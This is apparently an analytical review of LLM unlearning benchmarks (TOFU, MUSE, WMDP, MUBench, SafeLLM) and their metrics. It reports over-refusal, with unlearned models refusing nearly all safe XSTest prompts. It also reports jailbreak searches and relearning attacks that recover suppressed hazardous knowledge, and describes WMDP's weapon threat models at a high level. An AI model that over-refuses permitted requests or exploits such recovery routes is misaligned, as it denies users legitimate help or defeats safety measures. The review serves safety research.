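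Tuning probably explains part of this. Block and colleagues, for instance, chose each method's settings mainly for forget quality. Researchers may also calculate forget quality differently. On the 10% split, Cong and colleagues report 0.02 for Llama 3.1 before unlearning, while Maini and colleagues report about 10⁻¹⁹ for Llama 2. A TOFU ranking from one study is therefore hard to apply to another.

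Most of these new high scorers also leave the original weights alone. T3-Unlearning and EASE correct the model's predictions as it writes, and *Nullify* steers its internal activity. The facts about the authors are still in the weights, and anyone who has the model can switch the correction off. This may be acceptable for a company that runs the model on its own servers, but it offers little protection once the weights are public. Forget quality can't distinguish these cases, because it depends only on the model's output probabilities.

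Changing the weights doesn't guarantee removal either. In *Measure, Don't Optimize*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 398 public models after unlearning on the 10% split. They asked about forgotten authors without naming them. When the names didn't appear in the answers, the researchers looked for them in the models' middle layers. In 85% of the models, including some that passed the usual tests, the names appeared there more often than in the retain-only model. This share was lowest for NPO, at 46%.

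### Does the choice of reference answer matter?

Forget quality depends on one paraphrase and five wrong answers per question. In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) showed that scoring with other answers can give a very different result. They used gradient ascent to make Llama 3.1 8B unlearn the 1% split, and reported forget quality as a logarithm, so that 0 is perfect. The score improved from −20.7 to −5.0, but the model still recited some training answers word for word, including that one author's father was a florist and his mother a game developer. When they used the original answers instead of the paraphrases, the score dropped to −31.1.

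This example is weaker evidence against TOFU than it first appears. A score of −5.0 still fails the 0.05 threshold, so anyone following Maini and colleagues' rule would have rejected the model. A ROUGE score on the forget set would also have shown the recitation. But Cho and colleagues are right that a test with a few fixed answers can miss knowledge the model would express in another way.

The form of the question also matters. Each TOFU question is about either a forgotten author or a retained one, so Cong and colleagues wrote 232 questions that combine the two. They tested a small Llama model on the 1% split and used ROUGE to measure how much its responses overlapped with the forgotten answers. The score was 0.37 before unlearning and 0.28 for the retain-only model. SimNPO left it at 0.37, while EASE lowered it to 0.25. The original model was already bad at these combined questions, which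 left little room for differences.

Cho and colleagues propose an alternative called FADE, which needs no reference answers. For each question, it draws 100 answers from each model and checks how probable the other model finds them:

FADE = E_R[log(p_R / p_U)] + E_U[log(p_U / p_R)]

Here p_R and p_U are the probabilities that the retain-only and unlearned models assign to an answer, and E_R and E_U are averages over answers sampled from each model. Identical models score 0. The realistic target is the slightly higher score obtained by comparing two retain-only models trained with different random seeds.

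None of the five methods tested came near it. Gradient ascent and gradient difference moved further away as unlearning went on, and inverted hinge loss had almost perfect forget quality on the 10% split but a poor FADE score. The models' answers show why. When asked what one invented author's father did for a living, retain-only models guessed occupations, such as a dermatologist in Taipei or a videographer. Unlearned models repeated the word "narratives", wrote gibberish or declined to answer.

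*TILDE* (2026), which presents a method for image models, has since adopted FADE. Cong and colleagues partly address the critique by comparing the full distributions of truth ratios, where EASE is much closer to the retain-only model than SimNPO is. But this comparison uses the same reference answers, so it doesn't resolve the objection.

FADE penalises a model for refusing, which is a drawback when the material is harmful. It does this because a model that was never trained on an author would usually make something up. The penalty is reasonable for privacy, since a refusal can reveal that something was deleted. But if someone asks for help with a weapon, a refusal is better than a plausible guess.

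### MUSE and the facts that appear on both sides

MUSE replaces invented biographies with real text: BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels. Its starting models had not seen this material, so Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, could still make retain-only models by fine-tuning. They ask whether an unlearned model

1. no longer repeats the text word for word,
2. can no longer answer questions about it,
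3. gives no sign that it ever trained on it,
4. keeps its performance on the retain set,
5. copes with larger forget sets, and
6. copes with several requests in a row.

The third criterion uses an attack meant to distinguish forgotten texts from similar texts that were not in the training data, based on the probability the model assigns to them. Forgetting too much can reveal the deletion, as can forgetting too little, because an extremely low probability shows that the model was trained against the text. In the 2024 tests on news, only plain gradient ascent came close to the retain-only model on this criterion, but the resulting model had lost all its utility. Utility also fell as forget sets grew and as unlearning requests accumulated.

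Newer methods do better on this comparison too. On questions about the news articles to be forgotten, EASE scores 32.3 out of 100 and the retain-only model scores 31.7. On the retain set, EASE scores 49.9 and the retain-only model scores 56.0.

In real text, the same fact can appear in both the forget set and the retain set, and a model that retains such a fact has not failed to unlearn. TOFU largely avoids this problem. Jiang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *From Chaos to Clarity*, built a tool called LUCID to look for these shared facts. It turns each text into short statements, such as "Harry Potter – attends – Hogwarts School", and looks for exact matches. By this count, 31.7% of the facts in the news forget set and 33.7% of those in the books forget set also appear in the retain data.

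Jiang and colleagues then wrote questions for all the facts in the news forget set and counted how often unlearned models still answered correctly. Removing the shared facts cut the number of correct answers by 71–73%. Much of that drop came from asking fewer questions (69,609 instead of 126,224), but the share of questions answered correctly also fell by about half, from 11–14% to 5–7%. The shared facts therefore make unlearning methods look worse than they are.

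These numbers are rough, because only 76% of the extracted news facts and 61% of the book facts were accurate in a manual check. MUSE's retain-only models also correct for some of the overlap, since they can answer questions about shared facts. Separately, MUSE's questions cover only 0.8% of the extracted news facts and 7.1% of the book facts, so a model could remember a great deal that the benchmark doesn't test.

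### What TOFU can show about harmful content

TOFU can show whether a method removes a known list of facts without damaging the model's knowledge of neighboring facts. Most tests on harmful content can't check this as precisely because they have no retain-only model for comparison. If a method severely degrades the model even on TOFU, there is good reason to examine its side effects elsewhere closely.

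RMU had a utility of zero on both splits in Block and colleagues' tests, but that isn't a good reason to rule the method out. Zhu and colleagues used it to bring Llama 3's accuracy on WMDP's biosecurity exam down almost to chance. RMU was made for a broad subject, while TOFU requires a much finer distinction, between one invented novelist and another.

A pass is weaker evidence of safety than of privacy, because in a test of dangerous knowledge, the few items a model still remembers could be the ones that matter most. On the 10% split, a model could fully remember the material for 38 of the 400 questions, almost two authors' worth, and still pass if it matched the retain-only model on the rest. On the 1% split, it could remember 12 of the 40.

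A retain-only model is also a less reliable standard for harmful content than for invented authors. A model that never read the dangerous texts could still give dangerous help, because it may rebuild the dangerous knowledge from harmless texts. An unlearned model that matched it perfectly could give the same help.

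## WMDP: exams on hazardous knowledge

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) consists of three multiple-choice exams, on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Unlike TOFU, it has no retain-only model to compare against, so researchers try to lower the model's exam scores to chance level while changing its behavior elsewhere as little as possible.

The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, and the data company Scale AI led the project. Developing the questions cost over $200,000. Most tests of dangerous abilities were private at the time, and each covered only a few ways to cause harm. Li and colleagues thought this held back research on safeguards and wanted a public exam that anyone could run automatically. But publishing the most dangerous questions with their answers would help attackers.

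### Proxy questions

Li and colleagues wrote proxy questions for the exams. They sort knowledge into three levels of hazard. In biology, the lowest level is textbook material, such as what mitochondria do, the middle level is expert virology, and the highest is instructions for making a weapon. The exams test only the middle level, assuming that a model that loses this knowledge will also lose the highest level.

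Some questions cover precursors to dangerous knowledge, such as published research on making known viruses more dangerous, which a person would have to understand before developing new ones. Others cover topics close to dangerous knowledge. Chemical synthesis, for example, ranges from harmless to very sensitive, so the question writers stayed near the edge of the sensitive part. The remaining questions cover components, such as the parts of a cyberweapon. A model that can't explain any of these parts will be of little help in building the weapon. Many of them also have legitimate uses, so the writers preferred those used mainly for attacks.

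The assumption is safer for precursors and components than for neighbours. Someone who lacks a necessary step can't complete the process, but two neighbouring facts may share little besides their subject, so a model could lose one and keep the other.

Li and colleagues also point out that a high score doesn't make a model dangerous, because the model may be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan. They argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help. That holds only if low scores on multiple-choice questions reflect missing knowledge, which later studies have disputed.

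### How experts wrote and checked the questions

Academics and technical consultants began with threat models, which describe the steps an attacker would have to take, and then wrote questions that someone might face at each step.

The biology threat model covers planning an attack, repeatedly designing, building and testing an agent, and then releasing it. It focuses on agents that could cause a pandemic. The writers deliberately left some areas out, so the exam covers least the topics where a published answer could do the most harm. For the release stage, they relied mostly on historical cases and added nothing about releasing pandemic agents. For the building stage, they mainly used knowledge that a person with little skill could already find online.

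A common objection to testing knowledge is that materials and equipment are the real obstacle to making a biological weapon. Li and colleagues reply that laboratory automation and outsourcing may lower that obstacle, and that some kinds of knowledge help people get around it. They add that knowing about more harmful agents raises the expected damage even if the other obstacles remain. These are reasons to care about what a model knows, but they don't establish how much removing that knowledge reduces risk.

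The cybersecurity threat model has four stages: gathering information about a target, finding a weakness and preparing a way to exploit it, breaking in, and keeping control without being noticed. Of the 1,987 questions, 1,242 concern the second stage, which is often the hardest for attackers and where Li and colleagues expected AI to help most. Only 20 concern information gathering. About 880 questions give the model code or network data to interpret, so they test skill as much as recall. Programmers need the same skill to find bugs, which makes it harder to say what a model should forget.

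In chemistry, the stages run from obtaining materials to deploying a weapon. The largest group of questions, 127 of 408, covers general knowledge about the substances.

At least two experts from different organisations checked every question for quality. Li and colleagues dropped all questions that experts flagged as sensitive. Most of the concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two more experts reviewed each question in those exams for sensitive information. The team also worked with outside lawyers to check that publication would comply with US export controls, which restrict the spread of military and dual-use technology.

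Li and colleagues released WMDP in March 2024 with 4,157 questions and an unlearning method called CUT. The revised version, which they published at a machine learning conference later that year, has 3,668 questions (1,273 in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry) and replaces CUT with RMU. Scores from the two versions are close but not strictly comparable.

### What the unlearning method gets to see

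The forget set consists of research papers and GitHub passages, not the exam questions. The *WMDP Benchmark* page on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and data, lists the questions (about 3,700 entries) and the biology forget set (about 24,500 entries) as separate downloads.

WMDP therefore tests generalisation, unlike TOFU, which gives the method every fact it has to remove.

Li and colleagues didn't try to unlearn chemistry, so the chemistry exam is a useful control. Zephyr-7B, a small open chat model, scored 45.8% on it both before and after unlearning biology and cybersecurity. Yi-34B, a larger open model, lost about three points. So the method did not simply make the models worse at answering questions about weapons.

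### CUT and RMU

CUT and RMU both act on a model's internal activity instead of its answers. Each layer of a model turns every token in a text into a long list of numbers, which the next layer takes as input. Both methods scramble this list when the text is hazardous and leave it unchanged when the text is ordinary.

Let h(t) be the activity at one chosen layer for token t, and h₀(t) the activity of the original model at the same place. Let u be a random direction of length 1, chosen once before training starts, and c a number that sets how large the activity should become. Li and colleagues define two losses for RMU:

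L_forget = average of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² over the tokens of hazardous text

L_retain = average of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖² over the tokens of ordinary text

and minimise

L = L_forget + α L_retain

where α sets the balance between them. The forget loss is smallest when every token of a hazardous text produces the same large, meaningless activity, c·u. The later layers then have nothing useful to work from. The retain loss is zero as long as the model processes ordinary text exactly as it did before.

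CUT used the same idea, but instead of a random u, it steered the activity towards a pattern meant to resemble that of a novice in the subject. Li and colleagues found that the direction made no difference and that the method worked because it made the activity larger. RMU is the simplified version. Their explanation may be incomplete, because Atil and colleagues later had some success with a variant that controls only the direction of the activity, not its size.

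RMU also takes little compute. It changes only the MLP weights in three neighbouring layers, in the early or middle part of the network. To unlearn both biology and cybersecurity, it alternates between them with each update. On Yi-34B, the activity on hazardous text suddenly grew after around 200 updates, while the activity on ordinary biology and computing texts stayed roughly the same.

Li and colleagues used Wikipedia articles as the ordinary text. They had also collected retain sets of general biology and general computing, but RMU worked better when the ordinary text was clearly different from the hazardous text. If the two are similar, the retain loss partly restores what the forget loss has just disrupted. Using Wikipedia hurt the model's performance in the subjects closest to the exams.

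### Results in 2024

In the launch version, CUT lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the biology exam from 65.5% to 29.3%, while its MMLU score went from 58.5% to 57.0%. Corrected for guessing, the share of biology answers that the model knew is (accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75, which gives

(0.655 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.54 before unlearning

(0.293 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.06 after unlearning

Corrected for guessing, the share of questions the model could answer fell from about 54% to about 6%. The correction assumes that a model can either answer a question or only guess at random. A model that could answer none of the questions but could rule out one wrong option on each would score about 33%, so a score of about 30% may reflect vague familiarity with the whole subject instead of firm knowledge of a small part of it.

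The next table shows RMU's results on the revised version, along with those of three older methods that Li and colleagues tried on Zephyr-7B. MT-Bench is a conversation test that GPT-4 scores out of 10. The other columns are percentages.

| Model and method | Biology | Cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, no unlearning | 63.7 | 44.0 | 58.1 | 7.33 |
| Zephyr-7B, LLMU | 59.5 | 39.5 | 44.7 | 1.00 |
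| Zephyr-7B, SCRUB | 43.8 | 39.3 | 51.2 | 1.43 |
| Zephyr-7B, SSD | 50.2 | 35.0 | 40.7 | 5.48 |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 31.2 | 28.2 | 57.1 | 7.10 |
| Yi-34B, no unlearning | 75.3 | 49.7 | 72.6 | 7.65 |
| Yi-34B, RMU | 30.7 | 29.0 | 70.6 | 7.59 |

Yi-34B's biology score, corrected for guessing, fell from 67% to 8%. RMU was slightly less effective on Mixtral-8x7B, a third open model, and left its raw biology accuracy at 34.0%.

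The CUT scores were close to random chance, although Li and colleagues described them at the launch as being at chance level. On 1,273 questions, a model that only guesses will usually score between 22.6% and 27.4%, so RMU's 31.2% and 30.7% are too high to be the result of guessing. Either some knowledge was left, or the damaged models favoured an answer letter that happened to be correct more often.

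The cybersecurity results are less impressive than they look because the models knew little about the subject before unlearning. Zephyr-7B's original score of 44.0% is about what a model would get if it knew only a quarter of the answers and guessed the rest. Even GPT-4, which Li and colleagues included to show what a strong model could do, scored only 55.3% in cybersecurity, compared with 82.2% in biology.

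RMU easily beat three older methods, LLMU, SCRUB and SSD, but these were not strong baselines. Li and colleagues adapted LLMU, Yao and colleagues' gradient ascent method, from questions and answers to long documents. SCRUB trains a copy of a model to give different outputs from the original on the forget set and similar outputs on the retain set, and SSD weakens the weights that matter most for the forget set. Both come from image classification. Li and colleagues mention earlier evidence that SCRUB does badly when most of the relevant training data is missing, as it always is in WMDP. They did not test any of the three methods on the larger models.

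### Damage to neighbouring subjects

RMU lowered overall MMLU scores by no more than two points, but accuracy fell much more in some subjects. Each cell in this table gives accuracy in one subject before and after RMU.

| Model | College biology | Virology | College computer science | Computer security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 68.1 → 63.2 | 52.4 → 25.9 | 50.0 → 49.0 | 65.0 → 45.0 |
| Yi-34B | 88.9 → 84.0 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 63.0 → 57.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 |
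| Mixtral-8x7B | 82.6 → 81.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 | 64.0 → 67.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |

Accuracy held up fairly well in general biology and computer science. In virology it fell to about chance for two of the three models, and Yi-34B's accuracy in computer security fell from 79% to 28%. MMLU's questions on these subjects are introductory, so they test knowledge from the lowest hazard level, which the models were supposed to keep.

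Li and colleagues report these losses and attribute them to the retain set, whose Wikipedia articles cover all kinds of subjects and so don't help RMU separate ordinary virology from dangerous virology. They published their unused biology and computing retain sets, hoping that later methods could make better use of them. WMDP has no questions on safe knowledge near the removed subjects, a gap that the later benchmark WMDP++ was built to fill.

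The WMDP paper also suggests a way to preserve access to useful knowledge that unlearning removes. A company could offer the unlearned model to the public and keep the original for approved users, such as virologists and security professionals. The company would then have to verify who its customers are and why they want the original model.

The same paper offers a harmless substitute for researchers who would rather not work with hazardous material. Its forget sets are made from openly licensed textbooks on economics, law and physics, and the matching MMLU subjects serve as exams. Closely related subjects, such as mathematics in the case of physics, are used to test for side effects. RMU substantially lowered physics scores and changed mathematics scores only a little. However, separating physics from mathematics is easier than separating expert virology from introductory virology, because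 the two subjects are less closely related.

### Do the public questions stand in for the secret ones?

WMDP's design depends on the assumption that a model that forgets the proxy questions also forgets more dangerous things. Li and colleagues tested this directly with a private exam of 122 biology questions, which they had removed during the review because they contained sensitive information. Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the private questions was similar to its accuracy on the public ones, both before and after RMU with the same forget set.

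This is the best evidence for the use of proxy questions, because a method that had removed only the less sensitive part of the subject would have failed. But the private exam has only 122 questions. A guesser would usually score between 17% and 33%, so the exam could easily miss a moderate amount of remaining knowledge. The check covers only one model, one method and one subject. The private questions also have the same four-choice format as the public ones, so any weakness in that format would affect both exams equally. The check also can't show whether the model could usefully help someone with a task that has many steps.

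### Early claims about robustness

The launch announcement claimed that unlearning, unlike refusal training, removes hazardous knowledge "from the model altogether". Li and colleagues supported this claim with two experiments, which they repeated with RMU in the revised paper.

In one experiment, the researchers trained probes on the model's internal activity to pick the right option on half of the exam questions, then tested the probes on the other half. At every layer, the probes did only slightly better than chance. This rules out the possibility that the model works out the right letter internally and then avoids saying it, but the weights may still hold knowledge that the scrambled activity fails to trigger.

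In the other experiment, an automated search looked for text that would get Yi-34B to answer a question it normally refused. The search quickly succeeded with the original model, but the unlearned model still produced only gibberish after more than seven hours of searching. Li and colleagues call the experiment qualitative, and they tried just one question from each subject.

The revised paper is more cautious than the launch announcement. Li and colleagues write that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it" because it changes only three layers. When they trained an unlearned model further on the cybersecurity forget set, its exam score recovered. They argue that RMU was made for a different situation, in which a company keeps the weights and can apply unlearning as the last step before release. Later studies have recovered the knowledge in other ways, including through prompts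 alone, which can work even when a company keeps the weights private.

### Letters and written answers

WMDP's scoring software, like most software for multiple-choice tests, compares the probabilities that the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D and takes the most probable letter as the answer. This always yields a letter, even if the model would never have written one of the four itself. Models that would have written gibberish, a refusal or a careful wrong answer can therefore get the same score.

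*LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied how much this matters. The researchers gave a question from the biology exam to two unlearned versions of Llama 3 8B, one treated with NPO and the other with RMU. Both chose a wrong letter, which counts as successful forgetting. When asked to write their answers, both produced nonsense.

To find out how common such differences are, Fan and colleagues compared 12 methods, which they sort into three families:

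- Divergence-driven methods push the model's predictions on the forget set away from the original ones. This family includes gradient difference, NPO, SimNPO and two versions of NPO designed to withstand later training.
- Representation misalignment methods disrupt the model's internal activity. The family consists of RMU, representation rerouting and two methods that try to make RMU harder to undo, called TAR and RMU+LAT.
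- Rejection-based methods train the model towards a refusal or a novice's answer. They include ELM and DPO, in which the model learns to prefer a refusal to its original answer. A third method, IDK+AP, trains the model to reply "I don't know" to forget questions and to answer others normally.

Fan and colleagues measured forgetting by accuracy on the biology exam and by an entailment score for written answers. The score measures how far a response agrees factually with the original model's answer, which they treat as correct. It runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The prompt includes a few sample answers to show the expected format, so that style alone doesn't lower the score. They measured utility with three multiple-choice tests, including MMLU, and two tests that require writing, GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and IFEval (following instructions such as a word limit).

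The clearest numbers come from a comparison of NPO and RMU on Qwen2.5-14B, a Chinese open model. All scores run from 0 to 1.

| Measure | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|
| Biology exam accuracy (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Entailment score (lower is better) | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| MMLU | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| MathQA, multiple choice | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| GSM8K, written answers | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| IFEval, written answers | 0.14 | 0.45 |

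The two methods score almost equally well on the multiple-choice tests. But the NPO model can no longer solve any school mathematics problems in writing, though it still does well on MMLU. Fan and colleagues call this over-forgetting.

Multiple-choice tests sometimes detect such damage. On Llama 3 8B, NPO and RMU lowered the biology exam score to almost the same level (0.28 and 0.27), but the NPO model scored only 0.46 on MMLU, compared with 0.60 for RMU. The low MMLU score showed that something was wrong, though not how badly the model wrote.

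Among the 12 methods tested on Llama 3 8B, the divergence-driven ones generally caused the most forgetting by either measure, but they also damaged written answers the most. When Fan and colleagues averaged the multiple-choice and written scores, the representation misalignment family scored highest overall, followed by the rejection-based methods. RMU was the best of the representation misalignment methods. TAR, which builds on RMU by adding protection against later training, did clearly worse than RMU on the written utility tests.

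The rejection-based methods did much worse than the others on the biology exam, and Fan and colleagues think this is why researchers rarely use them. Results were more varied for written answers. DPO had the best entailment score of these methods, and its scores on GSM8K and IFEval were close to the original model's. Fan and colleagues conclude that judging rejection-based methods by multiple-choice answers alone is short-sighted.

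That conclusion is reasonable for everyday use, since most people ask a chatbot questions and read its answers. For safety, the exam result may matter more. If a model declines to answer in writing but still picks the right letter, the knowledge has been suppressed rather than removed. The multiple-choice format detects this because the scoring procedure gives the model no way to refuse.

A low entailment score can mean that a model knows nothing about the subject, declines to answer or has broken down, and the score alone doesn't show which. The score also has no equivalent of the 25% mark. Without a retain-only model, nobody knows what a model without the knowledge would score, so it is unclear whether the difference between 0.28 and 0.34 means anything. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that they relied mostly on automatic measures and that human judges would add evidence about answer quality.

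They also measured how well the forgetting lasts, and the ranking of the methods again depended on the test. After further training on samples from the forget set, Qwen's score rose to 0.69 with NPO and to 0.79 with RMU. After training on unrelated mathematics problems, it rose to 0.60 with NPO but stayed at 0.32 with RMU. Storing the weights of Llama 3 8B at lower precision, a common way to save memory, hardly changed its score on the biology exam with either method. On MUSE, the same change raised the score for remembered facts with NPO from 2.1 to 30.3 out of 100.

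## Tests that judge responses to harmful requests

Tests of harmful behaviour, such as writing a threat or a scam email, start from a forget set of harmful requests paired with harmful responses. After unlearning, researchers give the model some of the same requests and some new ones, and a classifier or judge model decides which responses are harmful. The main score is the harmful-response rate:

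H = number of harmful responses / number of harmful requests

Requests outside the forget set matter more than those in it, because a model could learn to avoid the examples in the set and still answer similar requests.

A low rate of harmful responses can mean that the model has forgotten the material, now refuses, or no longer writes sensible text. Early tests made little attempt to distinguish these cases.

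### The early tests

Yao and colleagues tested three models on 200 requests from their forget set, 200 new harmful requests and 200 ordinary questions. All the harmful requests came from PKU-SafeRLHF. A moderation model trained on the same dataset judged the responses. The researchers expected the shared data to make its judgments accurate, but it could also make the model miss the same kinds of harm that the forget set misses.

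Gradient ascent, with an extra term to protect ordinary answers, cut the rate of harmful responses to new requests from 53% to 3% on OPT-1.3B and from 51.5% to 1% on Llama 2 7B. Most of the resulting responses were blank or nonsense. Yao and colleagues accepted this because their forget set contained only examples of what the model should not write.

After unlearning, the diversity score, which is the share of distinct tokens in a response, fell from 0.80 to 0.10 for OPT-1.3B on new harmful requests. Fluency was also measured, but was marked "not meaningful" when one repeated character made up more than 80% of the text. A variant that also trained the model to give unrelated, harmless answers to harmful requests kept diversity at 0.82 on this model, with a harmful-response rate of 7%. On the two larger models, the variant's responses were mostly repeated characters too.

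A fall in a model's rate of harmful responses can be weak evidence of unlearning, because it can happen without any training aimed at harmful content. In one baseline, OPT-2.7B was trained further on ordinary books, with no harmful examples, and its rate of harmful responses to new harmful requests fell from 52.5% to 16%. Its answers to ordinary questions also got worse.

The next year, Liu, Dou and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safer Large Language Models through Machine Unlearning*, used the same dataset with GPT-4 as the judge. They showed GPT-4 21 example responses with explanations, three for each of seven kinds of response. Three kinds count as harmful:

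- instructions that answer the harmful request
- instructions for some other harmful act
- random text that contains sensitive words

The judge counts the other four kinds of response as harmless: blank responses, random text without sensitive words, irrelevant answers and refusals. It therefore scores "Sky is blue, grass is green" the same as a polite explanation of why the model won't help.

SKU is an elaborate version of task vectors, in which a copy of the model learns to be harmful in varied ways and to answer ordinary questions differently before its weight changes are subtracted from the original. The SKU paper measures fluency with perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token under a reference model, here the small, older GPT-2. A perplexity of 20 means that GPT-2 is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. Gibberish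 scores much higher than fluent text.

On Llama 2 7B, gradient ascent cut the rate of harmful responses to new harmful requests from 55% to 1%, but it raised the perplexity of the model's answers to ordinary questions from about 20 to over 1,000. SKU cut the rate to 3.5% with a perplexity of about 25, so the model still wrote readable text. However, perplexity doesn't show whether that text answers the question. On a measure of similarity in meaning to the original model's answers, the original scored 0.85 and SKU −1.21, so SKU had changed the ordinary answers a lot.

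The test sets were also small, with 100 prompts of each kind. If a model gives 3 harmful responses to 100 requests, its true rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 8%. SKU's 3.5% and its closest rival's 5% are therefore too close to rank.

### MUBench

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The gains do not make up for the losses*, object to counting blank or irrelevant answers as successes. They consider such answers irresponsible for an assistant meant to be honest as well as harmless. They also complain that earlier tests ignored over-refusal and measured utility mainly by perplexity. Their benchmark, MUBench, gives credit only for a meaningful refusal and combines 18 existing datasets to measure safety, over-refusal and utility.

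To test safety, it measures how many requests the model refuses from four collections of harmful requests, and how often ten kinds of jailbreak succeed. A classifier sorts each response into one of six categories. Five of them count as refusals, including disputing the assumption behind a question, presenting both sides, referring the user to an expert and admitting ignorance. If a model had really forgotten something and answered that it didn't know, the response would therefore count as a refusal.

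Zhao and colleagues use XSTest and OKTest to measure over-refusal. XSTest has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, in ten groups of 25, such as where to buy a can of coke or how to build a weapon in Minecraft. OKTest has 300 safe questions containing words from a list of sensitive terms. Three people read the responses to both sets, and only complete refusals are counted. The remaining 12 datasets test utility, including general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and conversation.

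Zhao and colleagues tested seven unlearning methods on three chat models with about 7 billion weights each. The forget set was 1,400 harmful examples from BeaverTails, which covers 14 categories of harm, and the retain set was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They stopped each method before the model lost the ability to give meaningful responses, as a sensible developer would, so the results don't show how easily each method can cause that loss.

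The table gives their results for Llama 2 Chat. All columns are percentages except MT-Bench, which is scored out of 10. The harmful requests are new ones from BeaverTails.

| Method | Harmful requests refused | Jailbreaks that succeed | XSTest refusals | OKTest refusals | Average of other utility tests | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 66.3 | 53.3 | 8.0 | 4.7 | 51.3 | 4.96 |
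| Gradient ascent | 96.3 | 1.3 | 98.7 | 56.3 | 47.9 | 2.65 |
| Gradient ascent with unrelated answers | 93.2 | 12.5 | 99.7 | 53.0 | 48.2 | 3.55 |
| NPO | 84.8 | 39.3 | 54.8 | 49.7 | 50.2 | 4.07 |
| Task vector | 89.5 | 25.6 | 46.0 | 43.0 | 51.4 | 4.17 |
| Ethos | 94.0 | 22.1 | 57.2 | 25.0 | 44.5 | 4.27 |
| RMU | 66.1 | 52.6 | 8.0 | 4.7 | 51.2 | 5.06 |
| SKU | 65.0 | 52.3 | 8.9 | 7.3 | 51.4 | 5.25 |

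Gradient ascent has excellent results in the first two columns, but the model trained with it also refuses nearly every safe prompt in XSTest, so it has mostly stopped distinguishing safe requests from harmful ones that look similar. Zhao and colleagues call the general pattern a trilemma, because the methods that make the model safer also make it refuse harmless requests and reduce its utility. RMU and SKU avoid these side effects because they hardly change the model's behaviour.

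A rough measure of how well a model tells harmful prompts from safe ones is the percentage of harmful prompts it refuses minus the percentage of safe prompts it refuses. With XSTest, the original Llama scores 58 points, and all five methods that improved safety score lower, from 44 for the task vector down to slightly below zero for both versions of gradient ascent. With OKTest, the original scores 62 and four of the five methods again score lower, but Ethos, a task-vector method that tries to separate harmful from general knowledge before subtracting the vector, scores 69. Measured over-refusal therefore depends a good deal on which safe prompts a benchmark includes.

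Most of the loss in utility is in conversation. Gradient ascent almost halved the MT-Bench score but lowered the average score on the other tests, many of which are multiple choice, by only three points. The unlearned models had become so sensitive that they criticised the wording of harmless requests or refused them. Fan and colleagues found a similar gap between multiple-choice and written tests on WMDP, though there the written answers had broken down.

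The trade-off is milder on the other two models, Mistral and Vicuna, which start with far fewer refusals. On Mistral, Ethos raised refusals of new BeaverTails requests from 28% to 71%, while XSTest refusals rose only from 0% to 3.6%. The jailbreak success rate fell from 87% to 53%. However, MT-Bench fell from 5.64 to 4.96, and the other utility tests fell by about six points. Zhao and colleagues understate these results when they write that unlearning made a significant difference to safety only on Llama. Their claim is more accurate for gradient ascent, which raised Mistral's refusals by just six points.

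#### Why unlearning produces refusals

Unlearned models write refusals even though the forget set contains none. To find out why, Zhao and colleagues examined the models' internal activity. In the original Llama, harmful requests that the model refuses produce different activity from those it answers. Gradient ascent shifts the activity for both harmful requests and safe XSTest prompts towards the pattern for refused requests. RMU does not shift the activity for either.

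Llama had already learned to refuse through training on human preferences, and unlearning seems to make it do so more often. Results from two versions of Zephyr fit this explanation. Gradient ascent lowered average jailbreak success from 74% to 61% on the version trained on preferences, but raised it from 77% to 85% on the version trained only on example answers.

Zhao and colleagues interpret the fall in successful jailbreaks as evidence that unlearning erases harmful knowledge, but their own analysis suggests otherwise. If harmful requests now trigger a refusal that the model could already give, unlearning has suppressed harmful responses and may have left the knowledge intact.

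### Newer results: SafeLLM and DualOptim+

Li, Wu and colleagues (*SafeLLM*, 2025) report low rates of harmful responses to harmful questions that were not in the forget set. They tested Vicuna, Llama 2 Chat and GPT-J, each with 6 or 7 billion weights, and compared their method with ordinary training on safe answers and with DPO. The table shows the percentage of jailbreak prompts that drew harmful responses on one of their two sets of new questions.

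| Model | Original | Training on safe answers | DPO | SafeLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 79.7 | 66.1 | 21.9 | 6.2 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 84.1 | 71.5 | 24.5 | 7.9 |
| GPT-J | 90.0 | 39.1 | 14.5 | 6.8 |

For questions without a jailbreak, both SafeLLM and DPO reduced the rate to 0%, from 7–10% for the original models. A test using only direct requests would not have shown the difference between them.

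A rate of 7% is still high for someone willing to keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 7% chance of success, ten attempts would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once.

The perplexity of harmless text rose only slightly, from 15.4 to 16.3 on Vicuna, so the model still seems to handle language well. But perplexity can't detect over-refusal, because a model can assign high probability to a good answer and still begin its own response with a refusal. General chat tests are more informative about over-refusal, and SafeLLM lost about five points on both of those used with Llama. Neither test focuses, as XSTest does, on safe questions that look dangerous.

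The SafeLLM paper goes too far in describing its model's forgetting as irreversible. The model's perplexity on harmful text rose from about 17 to over 10 million, but a model that assigns very low probability to particular harmful texts may still produce others. Yao and colleagues' model kept giving harmful responses long after its loss had risen sharply. Jailbreak prompts also can't show whether further training would bring the behaviour back.

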